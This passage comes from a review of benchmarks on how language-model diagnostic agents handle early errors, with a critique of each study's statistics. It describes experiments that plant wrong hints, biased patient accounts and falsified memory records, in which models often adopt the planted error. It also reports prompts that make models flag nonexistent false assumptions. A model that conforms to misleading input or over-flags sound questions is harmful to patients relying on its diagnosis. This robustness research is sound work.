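Fang and colleagues measure what happened to these early answers by dividing the share of cases that went from wrong to right by the share that went from right to wrong. They report a ratio of up to 10.6 for commercial models. Both shares are out of all the cases, not out of the wrong or right first answers, so with the symbols from the theory section the ratio is

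$$\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,\gamma}$$

where *p* is the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the correction rate and γ the corruption rate. Accuracy rises exactly when this ratio is above 1, so it is a sound test of whether the changes helped. But its size depends on how often the model started out right, and it does not mean that a wrong answer was 10.6 times as likely to change as a right one. The two rates can be worked out from the published figures, shown here for MedQA:

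| Model | First answer right | Wrong to right, of all cases | Right to wrong, of all cases | Ratio | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 11.8 | 85% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 10.3 | 50% | 1% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 34.2% | 4.3% | 8.0 | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 0.6 | 15% | 44% |

GPT-5-mini, a strong model, corrected most of its wrong first answers and kept nearly all of its right ones. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, fell from 36.2% to 29.8% as evidence came in.

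The paper's own data include ratios above 10.6. GPT-5-mini reached 11.8 on MedQA and 23.2 on another set, and a small medical model reached 38.8 on a set of 99 skin cases. These ratios are unstable because so few answers went from right to wrong. Claude's ratio on MedQA comes from about 29 corrections and three losses, and on the other four sets it had no losses, so the ratio is undefined.

The paper calls these changes self-correction, but every change followed new evidence. The first answer was often a guess from a fraction of the case, and by the last turn GPT-5-mini had the full case. It gets 95.5% of these cases right when given all the information at once, and it finished at 94.8% here, so having its early guess still in the conversation did almost no lasting damage. Kumaran and colleagues measured a preference for a visible earlier answer, but strong enough later evidence seems to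 overcome that preference, at least in a capable model.

### Asking for the diagnosis last

Fang and colleagues also ran the same cases with the question and options held back until the final turn, so that the model had nothing to answer before then. On MedQA, the share of right answers was as follows:

| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last | Whole case at once |
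|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% | 53.3% |

The abstract reports that deferring the question improves accuracy at the first commitment by up to 62.6%. That figure is the difference in percentage points for Med42-70B on the 99 skin cases. A large difference is unsurprising because, without the deferral, the model nearly always guessed before seeing any evidence, whereas its deferred answer was based on all of it.

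Comparing the final answers is more useful because it shows whether early commitment did lasting harm. Deferring the question raised the final score by 0.2 points for GPT-5-mini, almost 11 for Med42-70B and about 20 for Qwen2.5-3B. Claude appears to lose two points, but it never gave an answer in 22% of the question-first cases, and those cases don't count in its score. Qwen also left 27% unanswered, so its gain is only approximate.

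Deferring the question therefore prevents lasting harm mainly in weaker models. With a strong model, deferring matters if someone might act on the first answer, because a patient could receive the wrong treatment before the model corrects itself. GPT-5-mini's first answers were wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

The method is hard to use in practice, and Fang and colleagues describe it as an analytic control, not a realistic protocol. An agent that chooses its own tests needs some idea of what the disease might be, so it can't wait for all the evidence before thinking about the diagnosis. A developer could still have the agent complete a standard set of questions before asking it to name a disease, but MINT does not test this.

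Laboratory results led models to answer early. The researchers moved these results to different positions in 249 MedQA cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after seeing them in 75% of cases when they came in turn 2 of 10, 14% when they came in turn 5, and 8% when they came last. However, about 77% of its first answers were right in all three versions.

According to the abstract, saving such evidence for later also prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. The only difference of that size in the detailed results came from moving the question. With the laboratory results last both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.1% on its first answer when the question came first and 92.4% when the question came last. Moving the laboratory results from early to late lowered Claude's first-answer accuracy slightly, from 71.5% to 69.1%.

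### Questions that follow the opening complaint

If the agent has to ask for evidence, its first impression can determine what it finds out. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this with simulated patients who have one to four diseases at once. One language model plays the patient, and another can ask up to 20 questions and chooses its diagnoses from a list of candidate diseases.

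In one experiment, 195 patients each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 examined each patient twice, once starting with symptoms of one disease and once with symptoms of the other. It named the disease behind the opening symptoms in 65% of consultations, the other disease in 32%, and both in 17%. Each disease supplied the opening symptoms once per patient, so the difference must come from which symptoms appeared first. The effect was weaker in the open model Gemma-4, which named the disease behind the opening symptoms in 58% of consultations and the other in 41%.

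This shows that the opening influences the diagnosis, but not that it does so through the questions. To test that, the researchers took 216 consultations by four open models. After every question, a model with no access to the examining model's hypotheses read the transcript and listed the diseases that the evidence supported. The opening disease led an equally severe second disease by eight percentage points at the start and by 16 when the examining model stopped asking questions. The opening disease first appeared on the list after a median of four questions, and the second after 11. In 46% of consultations, the second disease had not appeared when the questions stopped.

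Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the evidence a model collects depends on the opening diagnosis. This is likely, but the analysis is not decisive. The interval for the final lead runs from 2 to 29 points, so the growth from 8 to 16 points could be due to chance. The reader also saw the questions, which can reveal what the examining model suspected.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.6's questions with those of a decision tree, using 168 pairs of simulated patients with respiratory diseases. Consultations with both patients in a pair began the same way, but one patient had a second disease as well. GPT-5.6 and the tree chose from the same menu of 49 questions. For patients with two diseases, GPT-5.6 used all 20 of its allowed questions in nearly every consultation, while the tree needed 7.5 on average. Each of the tree's questions also removed about twice as much uncertainty about the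 diagnosis as each of GPT-5.6's. GPT-5.6 was less likely than the tree to change its line of questioning when a second disease changed the answers.

The tree had an unfair advantage because the researchers trained it on more than 10,000 records from the same generator. It therefore fit this artificial population better than a doctor's knowledge could fit any real one. The size of the gap is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 compares with a doctor.

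The same experiment separates asking good questions from interpreting the answers, which OncoRounds could not do. These are the shares of patients with two diseases for whom the diagnosis was exactly right:

| Evidence | GPT-5.6 makes the diagnosis | A fixed statistical model makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPT-5.6's questions | 14% | 46% |
| Answers to the tree's questions | 23% | 73% |
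| Full record | 26% | 79% |

Better questions helped both. But GPT-5.6 was still wrong about three-quarters of these patients when it had the full record, often because it added diseases that the patient didn't have. Poor questions were only part of this model's problem with these patients, probably the smaller part. This is good reason to doubt that weak information-seeking alone explains the OncoRounds results, although diagnosing respiratory infections may differ from diagnosing blood cancers.

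Asking more questions did not help either. GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven, and when the researchers made it continue to 20, it added mostly wrong diagnoses. The four open models gave exactly the right diagnosis for 25% of patients with a single disease after three questions, but for 15% after 20. An agent that stops too early may therefore gain nothing from an instruction to keep asking, because it needs questions that could point to a different disease.

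GPT-5.6 named the second disease more often when the opening included two symptoms that both diseases share (51% of consultations) than when those two symptoms belonged to the first disease alone (37%).

*CLIMB* shows how an early impression shapes the questions a model asks, but it doesn't measure how often a model abandons a wrong impression. The opening disease in *CLIMB* is always one that the patient has, so a model that follows it ends up with an incomplete diagnosis, whereas the opening in the missed headache pointed to a disease that the patient didn't have.

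### Good final answers after weak lists of alternatives

The differential diagnosis matters even when it isn't the final answer, because a model can only look for diseases it has listed. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 case descriptions from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions on the differential diagnosis, suitable tests, final diagnosis and treatment plan, in that order, and received more information along the way. They were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis, where the share of answers that were not fully correct often exceeded 80%. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

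Models did worse on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. An answer was fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. A differential that missed one disease therefore failed, and a list can fail in many more ways than a single diagnosis. In the paper's regression analysis of question-level accuracy, differential questions scored about 21 percentage points below final-diagnosis questions. OncoRounds reports a similar gap of 23 points, with differentials the weakest part for all 32 models, but cautions that experts also disagree more about which alternatives belong on the list.

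Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the same models can do. They also kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation. The high scores on final diagnosis therefore suggest that a model can recover from a poor differential, provided that the decisive evidence still arrives.

In this test, the next set of results always came, whatever the model had answered, so leaving a disease off the list had no later consequences. In a clinic, doctors use the differential to decide which tests to order, so good final answers on complete cases will not help a patient whose disease was never on the list.

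### The same models in two tests

Three models were tested on both MINT and OncoRounds, so the difference between the two benchmarks can't be due only to the choice of models.

| Model | Wrong at first, right at the end: MINT (MedQA) | Imperfect at first, fully right at the end: OncoRounds | Right at first, wrong at the end: MINT (MedQA) | Fully right at first, imperfect at the end: OncoRounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
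| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 3 of 8 | 2% | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 5 of 8 | 1% | 5 of 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 1 of 11 | 6% | 5 of 9 |

MINT and OncoRounds differ most in how many correct diagnoses the models lost, probably mainly because OncoRounds expects more of an answer in later rounds. A model that repeats a fully correct answer from round 1 there will usually no longer be marked correct. In MINT, the correct option stays the same, so a model can stay correct by repeating its answer. Scoring every OncoRounds round on the disease category alone would hold the standard constant and show how many real losses remain.

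MINT's answer format also makes a wrong diagnosis easier to correct. The right disease is always one of a few options, so new evidence only has to make it look more likely than the others. In OncoRounds, the model has to produce the full diagnosis, including details, without any options to prompt it. The OncoRounds cases are also harder because they are complex and mostly involve relapsed, treatment-resistant or post-transplant disease.

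*CLIMB* gives the best estimate of how much diagnostic performance drops when a model has to ask for information, because it compares full records with interviews while keeping the patients, candidate list and scoring the same. For patients with one disease in its mostly adult set, Gemini-3.8-Flash gave exactly the right diagnosis in 76% of cases with the full record and 22% after an interview. GPT-5.6 fell only from 30% to 27%, but it started much lower. Every model's overall score fell when it had to ask. MINT does not measure this drop.

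In ordinary practice, an agent would have to ask for evidence and answer in free text, as in OncoRounds, but the disease that explains the patient's symptoms would often stay the same from start to finish, as in MINT. Neither benchmark tests that combination. The MINT results are best read as showing what a model can do when someone else collects the evidence, and the OncoRounds losses as an overestimate of how often models abandon a correct disease.

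### What simulated patients leave out

These simulated patients don't change while the model works. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, point out that in earlier staged tests, including the one by Nori and colleagues, delay does no harm, the patient gets neither better nor worse, and test results are available at the next step. The same is true of MINT and *CLIMB*. OncoRounds moves the patient from clinic to hospital to long-term treatment, but on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on how long the model takes within a round.

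Meincke and colleagues got more encouraging results with a training simulator for doctors in which time passes. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro treated four virtual patients, one each with low blood sugar, pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure. It read the screen, listened to recordings, ordered tests and gave treatment. It solved the cases at least as often as medical students had in more than 14,000 earlier runs, and matched or beat them on time and diagnostic accuracy. It ordered the most informative tests early, and its confidence roughly matched how often it was right, but it talked to the patient less than the students did. With only four cases, all of common conditions, the agent had few chances to start with a wrong diagnosis, so the study provides little evidence about whether it could recover from one.

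Simulated patients also limit what a model can find out. In OncoRounds, software matches each request to a list of items in the case, and 17% of requests were invalid. A sensible test that the case writer left out produces no result. The patient in CLIMB is a language model that receives the full list of findings and the latest question, but none of the earlier conversation, so it can't correct an earlier answer or mention a symptom it has just remembered, as real patients often do. The researchers chose this model because it answered from the record without inventing findings, whereas real patients can mislead a doctor without meaning to.

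All three benchmarks present cases as text, so they leave out what a doctor can see before asking anything, such as whether a patient is elderly, in pain or short of breath. These signs may lead the doctor to change course. The omission is realistic for an agent that communicates only in writing, since it would not see them either.

These gaps can make the models look better or worse. A benchmark that doesn't penalize delay favors an agent that is slow to revise its diagnosis. But real illnesses often become clearer as they progress, and a doctor who is unsure can ask the patient to come back in two days, an option none of the three benchmarks gives the model.

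## Experiments that plant an error early and follow it

To test whether an early mistake causes a later one, researchers insert a known mistake, keep everything else the same, and measure how many more final answers are wrong. A model that starts a simulated consultation with the wrong diagnosis often ends with a wrong one, but both mistakes may happen because the case is too hard for the model.

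Suppose a model sees 100 patients, 20 of whom have a disease that it can't recognize. It misdiagnoses those 20 at first and again after a retry, and gets the other 80 right both times. Every patient with a wrong first diagnosis also has a wrong final one, yet hiding the first diagnosis from the model would not help any of them. A researcher then adds a false statement, such as a long history of migraine, to the notes of the 80 patients whom the model diagnosed correctly. The model now gets 24 of them wrong. It gets only four wrong when the researcher makes a harmless edit instead, such as changing the order of the sentences. The false statement has therefore raised the failure rate from 5% to 30%, or by 25 percentage points. In general,

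$$\text{effect of the error} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{planted error}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{harmless edit})$$

The comparison needs the harmless edit because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which tests misleading suggestions on medical exam questions, filters out such erratic changes before attributing any to the suggestion. The technique of planting mistakes dates back at least to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), which altered steps in a model's reasoning to see whether the final answer changed.

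### Hints to a doctor whose diagnosis is shifting

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) planted hints in simulated consultations. Copies of GPT-4.1 played the doctor, the patient and a specialist. The doctor had ten turns with the patient and up to five with the specialist, and gave its best current diagnosis after every turn. Without hints, the doctor got 58% of 214 cases right.

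The researchers then looked for turns at which the diagnosis had just changed sharply, because they expected the doctor to be easiest to influence there. At such a turn, another copy of GPT-4.1, which knew the correct diagnosis, suggested a medical field to consider. One correct hint read "I think you should consider Dermatology. Subcategory: Cutaneous Cysts." A wrong hint had the same form but named the wrong field. These are the results for hints without supporting reasons:

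| Where the hint came | Cases | Right with no hint | Right after correct hints | Right after wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp change | 50 | 50% | 56% | 48% |
| During the patient interview only | 25 | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| During the specialist's turns only | 25 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| During both | 25 | 60% | 76% | 40% |
| One of three sharp changes | 25 | 19% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Two of three | 25 | 19% | 48% | 44% |
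| All three | 25 | 19% | 56% | 36% |

In the largest comparison, the system correctly diagnosed one fewer patient with the wrong hint and three more with the correct hint. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system is as sensitive to misleading input as to helpful input, but these differences are too small to support that. The biggest loss came from wrong hints during the interview, where correct diagnoses fell from 15 to 8 out of 25. This is much more than the loss of "up to 6%" in the abstract, but it probably overstates the usual effect because the researchers chose these 25 cases for having sharp changes in both phases.

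Accuracy fell from 44% to 36% as the number of wrong hints rose from one to three, which Liu and colleagues interpret as errors compounding. That is a difference of about two patients out of 25. When the wrong hints came with reasons, accuracy was 36%, 32% and 36%, with no steady decline. The reported baseline of 19% without hints is also doubtful, since it would mean that three wrong hints nearly doubled the doctor's accuracy. No whole number of patients out of 25 gives 19%, but four out of 21 does, and the paper reports the same baseline for a separate test on 21 cases, so the figure may have come from there by mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether repeated wrong hints do more damage than one.

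The transcripts show more about how a hint works. After wrong hints, the doctor ordered more tests and disagreed with the specialist more often. After correct ones, it tended to finish early and sometimes skipped the specialist. In one case, a patient taking the antipsychotic drug haloperidol had confusion, fever and stiffness. The hint suggested viral encephalitis and gave reasons. The doctor considered it, but still favored neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to such drugs, because the patient was rigid and sweating. It could reject the hint because it already had evidence for a different diagnosis, which the model in the failed headache dialogue lacked.

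Liu and colleagues did not test an uninformative hint, so some of the effect may come from the interruption itself. *SemVerBench* (2026), a benchmark about software versions, included one. On 61 hard questions, a tentative correct hint raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 67% to 97%, while a tentative wrong hint typically changed at most two of a model's answers. A model can check those answers against fixed rules, which is rarely possible with a diagnosis. The hints were also weaker than a colleague's firm opinion.

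### Patients who favor the wrong diagnosis

A much larger medical experiment planted the error in the patient's account. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) converted 1,273 exam questions into conversations with a patient played by GPT-4o-mini. In the standard version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, emphasized whatever supported it and played down the rest, but still included the contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

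| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |

This is strong evidence that a patient's wrong belief can cause a wrong diagnosis. The sample is large, and Zuo and colleagues ran every conversation condition three times, with similar results each time. The models' scores with a neutral patient were within six points of their scores when they read the case in a single prompt, so conversation alone was not the problem.

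For every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, but chance alone would produce a third because each question has three wrong options. Even without the patient's influence, models should choose this option more often than chance, because the researchers had picked the most plausible wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues see the matching errors as systematic conformity, but the fall in accuracy is better evidence that the models followed the patient.

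All six models are old, and the two strongest lost the least, but it would be risky to assume from this that current models are safe. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) put nine frontier models under escalating pressure to abandon a correct diagnosis, and found that diagnosing well at first did not guarantee that a model would keep its diagnosis. Zuo's test differs in that the patient gives a slanted history before the model has committed to a diagnosis.

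The slanted conversations still contained enough evidence for a better diagnosis. When o1-mini, an early reasoning model, read the finished transcripts and chose the answer, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. It may have done better because it reasons better or because it hadn't taken part in the conversations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Telling the original models to watch for bias, to consider everything relevant, or to separate facts from opinions helped little and inconsistently.

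### When double-checking makes matters worse

An instruction to check the reasoning can make a model perform worse. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) summarizes a benchmark by Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee, with 1,430 medical multiple-choice questions and 294 mathematics problems. The researchers gave ten open models a user's wrong answer, a faulty argument, or both, under 13 prompts. Telling the models to "verify the reasoning first" helped some, made no difference to others, and made four of the ten worse.

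The damage depended more on a model's reasoning ability than on its size. A weak reasoner asked to examine a faulty argument may write more text supporting it, which then becomes part of the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it. The counts also don't contradict Liu and Meng's finding that verifying first kept GPT-4o-mini from changing its own right answers to wrong ones, because that model was checking an answer it had worked out itself, while here a user had supplied the error. Yesil Science reports that the benchmark's findings also held for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the count of four in ten comes from models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

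In seven of the ten models, the wrong answer and the faulty argument together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that a safeguard needs to remove both, although Yesil Science infers that removing one is enough. For example, if the wrong answer alone lowers the score by 20 points, the argument alone by 15, and both together by 25, removing only the wrong answer recovers just 10 points, because the argument still lowers the score by 15. A diagnostic agent that deletes a wrong diagnosis from its notes but keeps the reasons for it may therefore gain less than expected.

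Stronger warnings can also lead models to find errors where there are none. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle cancer questions that contain a false assumption. Precautionary prompts raised the models' accuracy on these questions to 80%. But with those prompts, the models also found false assumptions in 41% of the questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and their scores on other medical benchmarks fell by 10% in relative terms. An experiment that plants an error in every case would not reveal either problem.

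### A wrong entry upstream of the treatment plan

An early error can also pass from one clinical agent to the next. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VIBEMed, a system in which one agent makes the diagnosis and another plans treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 complex cases, each with an error that could lead to unsafe treatment if missed. DeepSeek-V3.2 handled the cases in four ways, and a third model scored the results out of 40 on eight criteria.

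| Setup | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agent, then treatment agent | 39.20 | 35 |
| Diagnosis agent only | 36.97 | 32 |
| One model with no special role | 35.13 | 24 |
| Treatment agent only | 31.53 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two agents together detect upstream errors and reduce their spread. The scores are consistent with this, and the treatment agent's poor result on its own suggests that planning treatment without a new diagnosis is risky. But the experiment did not include error-free versions of the cases. The full system might lead by just as much on those, because it produces both a diagnosis and a treatment plan and the criteria reward completeness. The comparison also uses the total score across eight criteria, only two of which concern the detection or spread of errors. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the full system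 writes better answers than they are that it stops errors.

### Planted errors outside medicine

General experiments have better controls and follow the error through more steps. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a loop with feedback.

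A factual error in the shared input, where every agent that read it saw the error, lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw the error, accuracy fell by about two to four points. The other agents still had the correct information and could usually outweigh the mistake. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

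This matters for a diagnostic agent because the patient's notes are shared input. If the notes contain a false history of migraine, adding a critic and a second diagnostician who read the same notes may help little. A retry loop is probably closer to this situation than to a single misinformed agent, since each attempt reads the same history. The arrangement of the agents also mattered in Yu's tests, where one model's accuracy fell only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop but from 38% to 8% when all the agents exchanged messages with one another.

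Finding the source of an error is harder than measuring the damage. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from the changes in all the agents' outputs. When they looked at each agent's change on its own, they identified the right agent 43% of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%.

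Errors in stored memory can do even more damage. *MemDoctor* edited an agent's records of earlier conversations, then asked questions that depended on those records. As a harmless control, it reordered the sentences in the same records.

| Edit to the record | Edits tested | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after harmless edit | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible wrong value | 133 | 45% | 2% | 43 |
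| The fact left out | 130 | 28% | 3% | 25 |

The agent quoted the altered record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers caused by false values. Without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases, because its answer agreed with its records. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in memory, compared with 65% of the omissions. For a patient with suspected giant cell arteritis, a false entry of "no jaw pain" may therefore be more dangerous than no entry about the jaw. An agent might still ask for missing information, but it has little reason to repeat a question that its notes already answer.

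A false value raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory held the correct fact, but by only 10 points when another record or image did. The protection from duplicate evidence depends on the copies being independent. If an agent copies a wrong value from one summary into the next, all the records will agree, and a check against memory won't catch the error.

### Following errors that nobody planted

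Studies of natural failures show where errors occur in ordinary use, but they are weaker evidence about cause than experiments that plant errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on general tasks. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the first consequential error occurred, and the median was 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

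Ignored evidence on this scale is a serious concern for diagnostic agents, which also form first impressions early. However, the percentages don't show how often an early error leads to failure, because the sample contains no successful runs. Some successful runs may also have had early errors and ignored evidence. Leaving them out also affects the finding that a deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs but no response removed it. Runs in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded, so they would not be in the sample.

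*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) covers successful runs as well as failures. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on it, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak marked the answer after each step and found that most unrepaired failures began with the planner. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner proposed a wrong answer about 40% of the time. When GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, the final answer was wrong in 23% of cases. With GPT-4o still as planner, but a Claude model as executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic, this fell to 9%.

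Gemini working alone was wrong on only 8% of these questions, so it may have answered them itself rather than caught another model's errors. Barrak's way of assigning blame favors the conclusion that planning matters most, because the planner gets the blame whenever all three agents answer wrongly, even if the other two would have missed the question without seeing the plan. The separate rates for each role are still useful. As a critic, GPT-4o repaired an answer in 5.2% of cases and spoiled one in 0.9%, while for Claude the figures were 3.0% and 1.9%. These seem to be shares of all cases, so they are not correction and corruption rates, which are shares of wrong and right answers respectively.

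### Does a planted error behave like the model's own?

Planted errors can only partly stand in for an agent's own. They are a fair test of how far a false statement spreads through notes, questions and memory, because once an error is in the prompt, the model gets the same words in later steps whoever wrote them, apart from the effect of role labels. They are a worse test of whether the agent will notice its own mistakes, which tend to occur where its knowledge is weak.

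Models are also more likely to adopt a plausible error. In MISP-Bench, they adopted a user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake, but 39% when it was less plausible. A model's own wrong diagnosis will usually be plausible, at least to that model, so a test that plants obviously wrong diagnoses will overstate how well an agent recovers from its own.

*HealthContradict* compares the two kinds of error more directly, using health questions and two small models. When Llama 3.1-8B had answered wrongly by itself, it kept its answer in 66.5% of cases after seeing a document with correct information. When it had answered correctly, it kept its answer in only 41.3% of cases after seeing a misleading document. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama trained on medical text, showed the reverse pattern, keeping 38.3% of its wrong answers and 68.1% of its right ones. Medical training seems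 to have made this model better at using evidence, but it still often kept its own errors when a document contradicted them.

The repair results in *MemDoctor* also suggest that natural errors are harder to fix. With up to five rounds and feedback on whether its answer was right, the agent recovered the correct answer in 62% of the planted failures. A smaller version of the agent, with three rounds and no feedback, recovered 94 of 467 natural failures (20%). Feedback, model size and the number of rounds all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of error alone. The smaller agent started at 73% accuracy and changed 44 of its 1,244 right answers to wrong ones. Correcting about 9% of its errors would have offset those losses, so its score rose by 2.9 points.

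A planted-error experiment also sets how often the error occurs, usually once per case. If a biased patient lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points, but only one patient in ten is biased, overall accuracy would fall by about two points. The frequency of a model's own errors has to be measured in cases where nobody has interfered, preferably those of real patients.

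## Agents on real patient records, and what is known from use

Hospital records naturally contain misleading symptoms and missing results, so they are a better test than constructed cases of how an agent would perform in practice. Researchers have run two agents, MIRA and Microsoft's MAI-DxO, on cases from real patients, and both made more correct diagnoses than the physicians in the same studies. However, the published scores cover only the final diagnosis, and an agent can score well without ever correcting itself.

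### MIRA and 574 emergency patients

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested the agent MIRA on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. MIRA works in a sealed copy of a record system, so its orders affect no real patient. A second language model plays the patient and answers from the history in the doctors' notes. MIRA can request a physical examination, blood tests, cultures and scans, and it receives the results from the patient's actual record. A planning tool built on o1-preview reads everything gathered so far and sets out the next steps. MIRA ends by admitting the patient with a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

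MIRA's diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis in 88.9% of cases. Each patient had one of eight diseases, and accuracy varied a good deal between diseases. MIRA missed two of 148 appendicitis cases, but its accuracy was 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia.

Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases given to MIRA, in the same sandbox. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, about 30 more cases than the four board-certified physicians, who got 78.1%. A group of six physicians with mixed experience got 71.1%.

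Part of this lead may come from the interface. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests in the records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28%. The sandbox had no ready-made panels, so users had to pick individual tests from a list of 246. A language model can do this easily, but a doctor who normally orders a standard panel with one click may well order fewer tests. The conditions were identical, as Ferber and colleagues say, but they probably suited MIRA better.

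A later version, MIRA-v2, has similar scores. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) ran it five times on each of 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. Its mean accuracy was 86.1% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5.

Five separate runs per patient can show whether an agent repeats its errors, but the mean accuracy alone cannot. An average of 91.7% could mean that the agent misdiagnosed the same 45 patients in all five runs, or that it misdiagnosed 227 patients once each and got them right the other four times. A fresh attempt would help nobody in the first case, whereas a majority vote over the five runs would correct every error in the second.

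### Patients with a misleading start

Ferber and colleagues limited the original test set to patients whose emergency department diagnosis corresponded to their main discharge diagnosis. They excluded patients admitted under a completely different working diagnosis because MIRA sees only results from the first 24 hours, and the decisive evidence might have come later. This is reasonable for a test of first encounters, but it removes many of the patients whose early symptoms misled real doctors. Those patients would best show whether an agent can recover from a wrong start. The 88.9% is probably too high for an unselected emergency department.

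The filter also affects the comparison with physicians. The test includes only patients whose original doctors had a matching diagnosis, so the 78.1% measures how well physicians diagnose through the sandbox and is weak evidence of how well they diagnose in person.

Some features of the sandbox also make it hard to study correction. It returns only the earliest result of each test, so MIRA can't repeat a blood test to see whether a value is rising, which is one way doctors discover that a first diagnosis was wrong. If the real patient never had a test, the sandbox returns a message that the result is unavailable, according to the paper's supplement. Nori and colleagues dropped this kind of reply from their own benchmark after early trials because it hinted that the agent was pursuing the wrong diagnosis, and had the software invent a plausible result instead. In MIRA's sandbox, an agent pursuing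 the wrong disease could get the same hint, but it might also miss the negative result that would have ruled the disease out.

One experiment tried to mislead MIRA by altering the simulated patient in six ways, for example by making the patient convinced that they had cancer or were perfectly healthy. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the alteration, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ferber and colleagues call the performance stable, but they tested each alteration on only 80 cases. The largest drop, which followed a change in the patient's sex, has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 17.5 points.

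The study also traces the order of MIRA's actions. For appendicitis, for instance, it usually took a history, requested an examination and blood tests, and then ordered scans. The traces don't show MIRA's leading diagnosis at each step, so the study doesn't report how often later evidence corrected a wrong early diagnosis or how often MIRA abandoned a right one.

### Microsoft's panel and its challenger

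MAI-DxO is the panel-of-doctors system that asked the patient in alcohol withdrawal about hand sanitizer. A single language model plays all five of its roles:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish the leading diagnoses |
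| Dr. Challenger | Looks for anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones of little value |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

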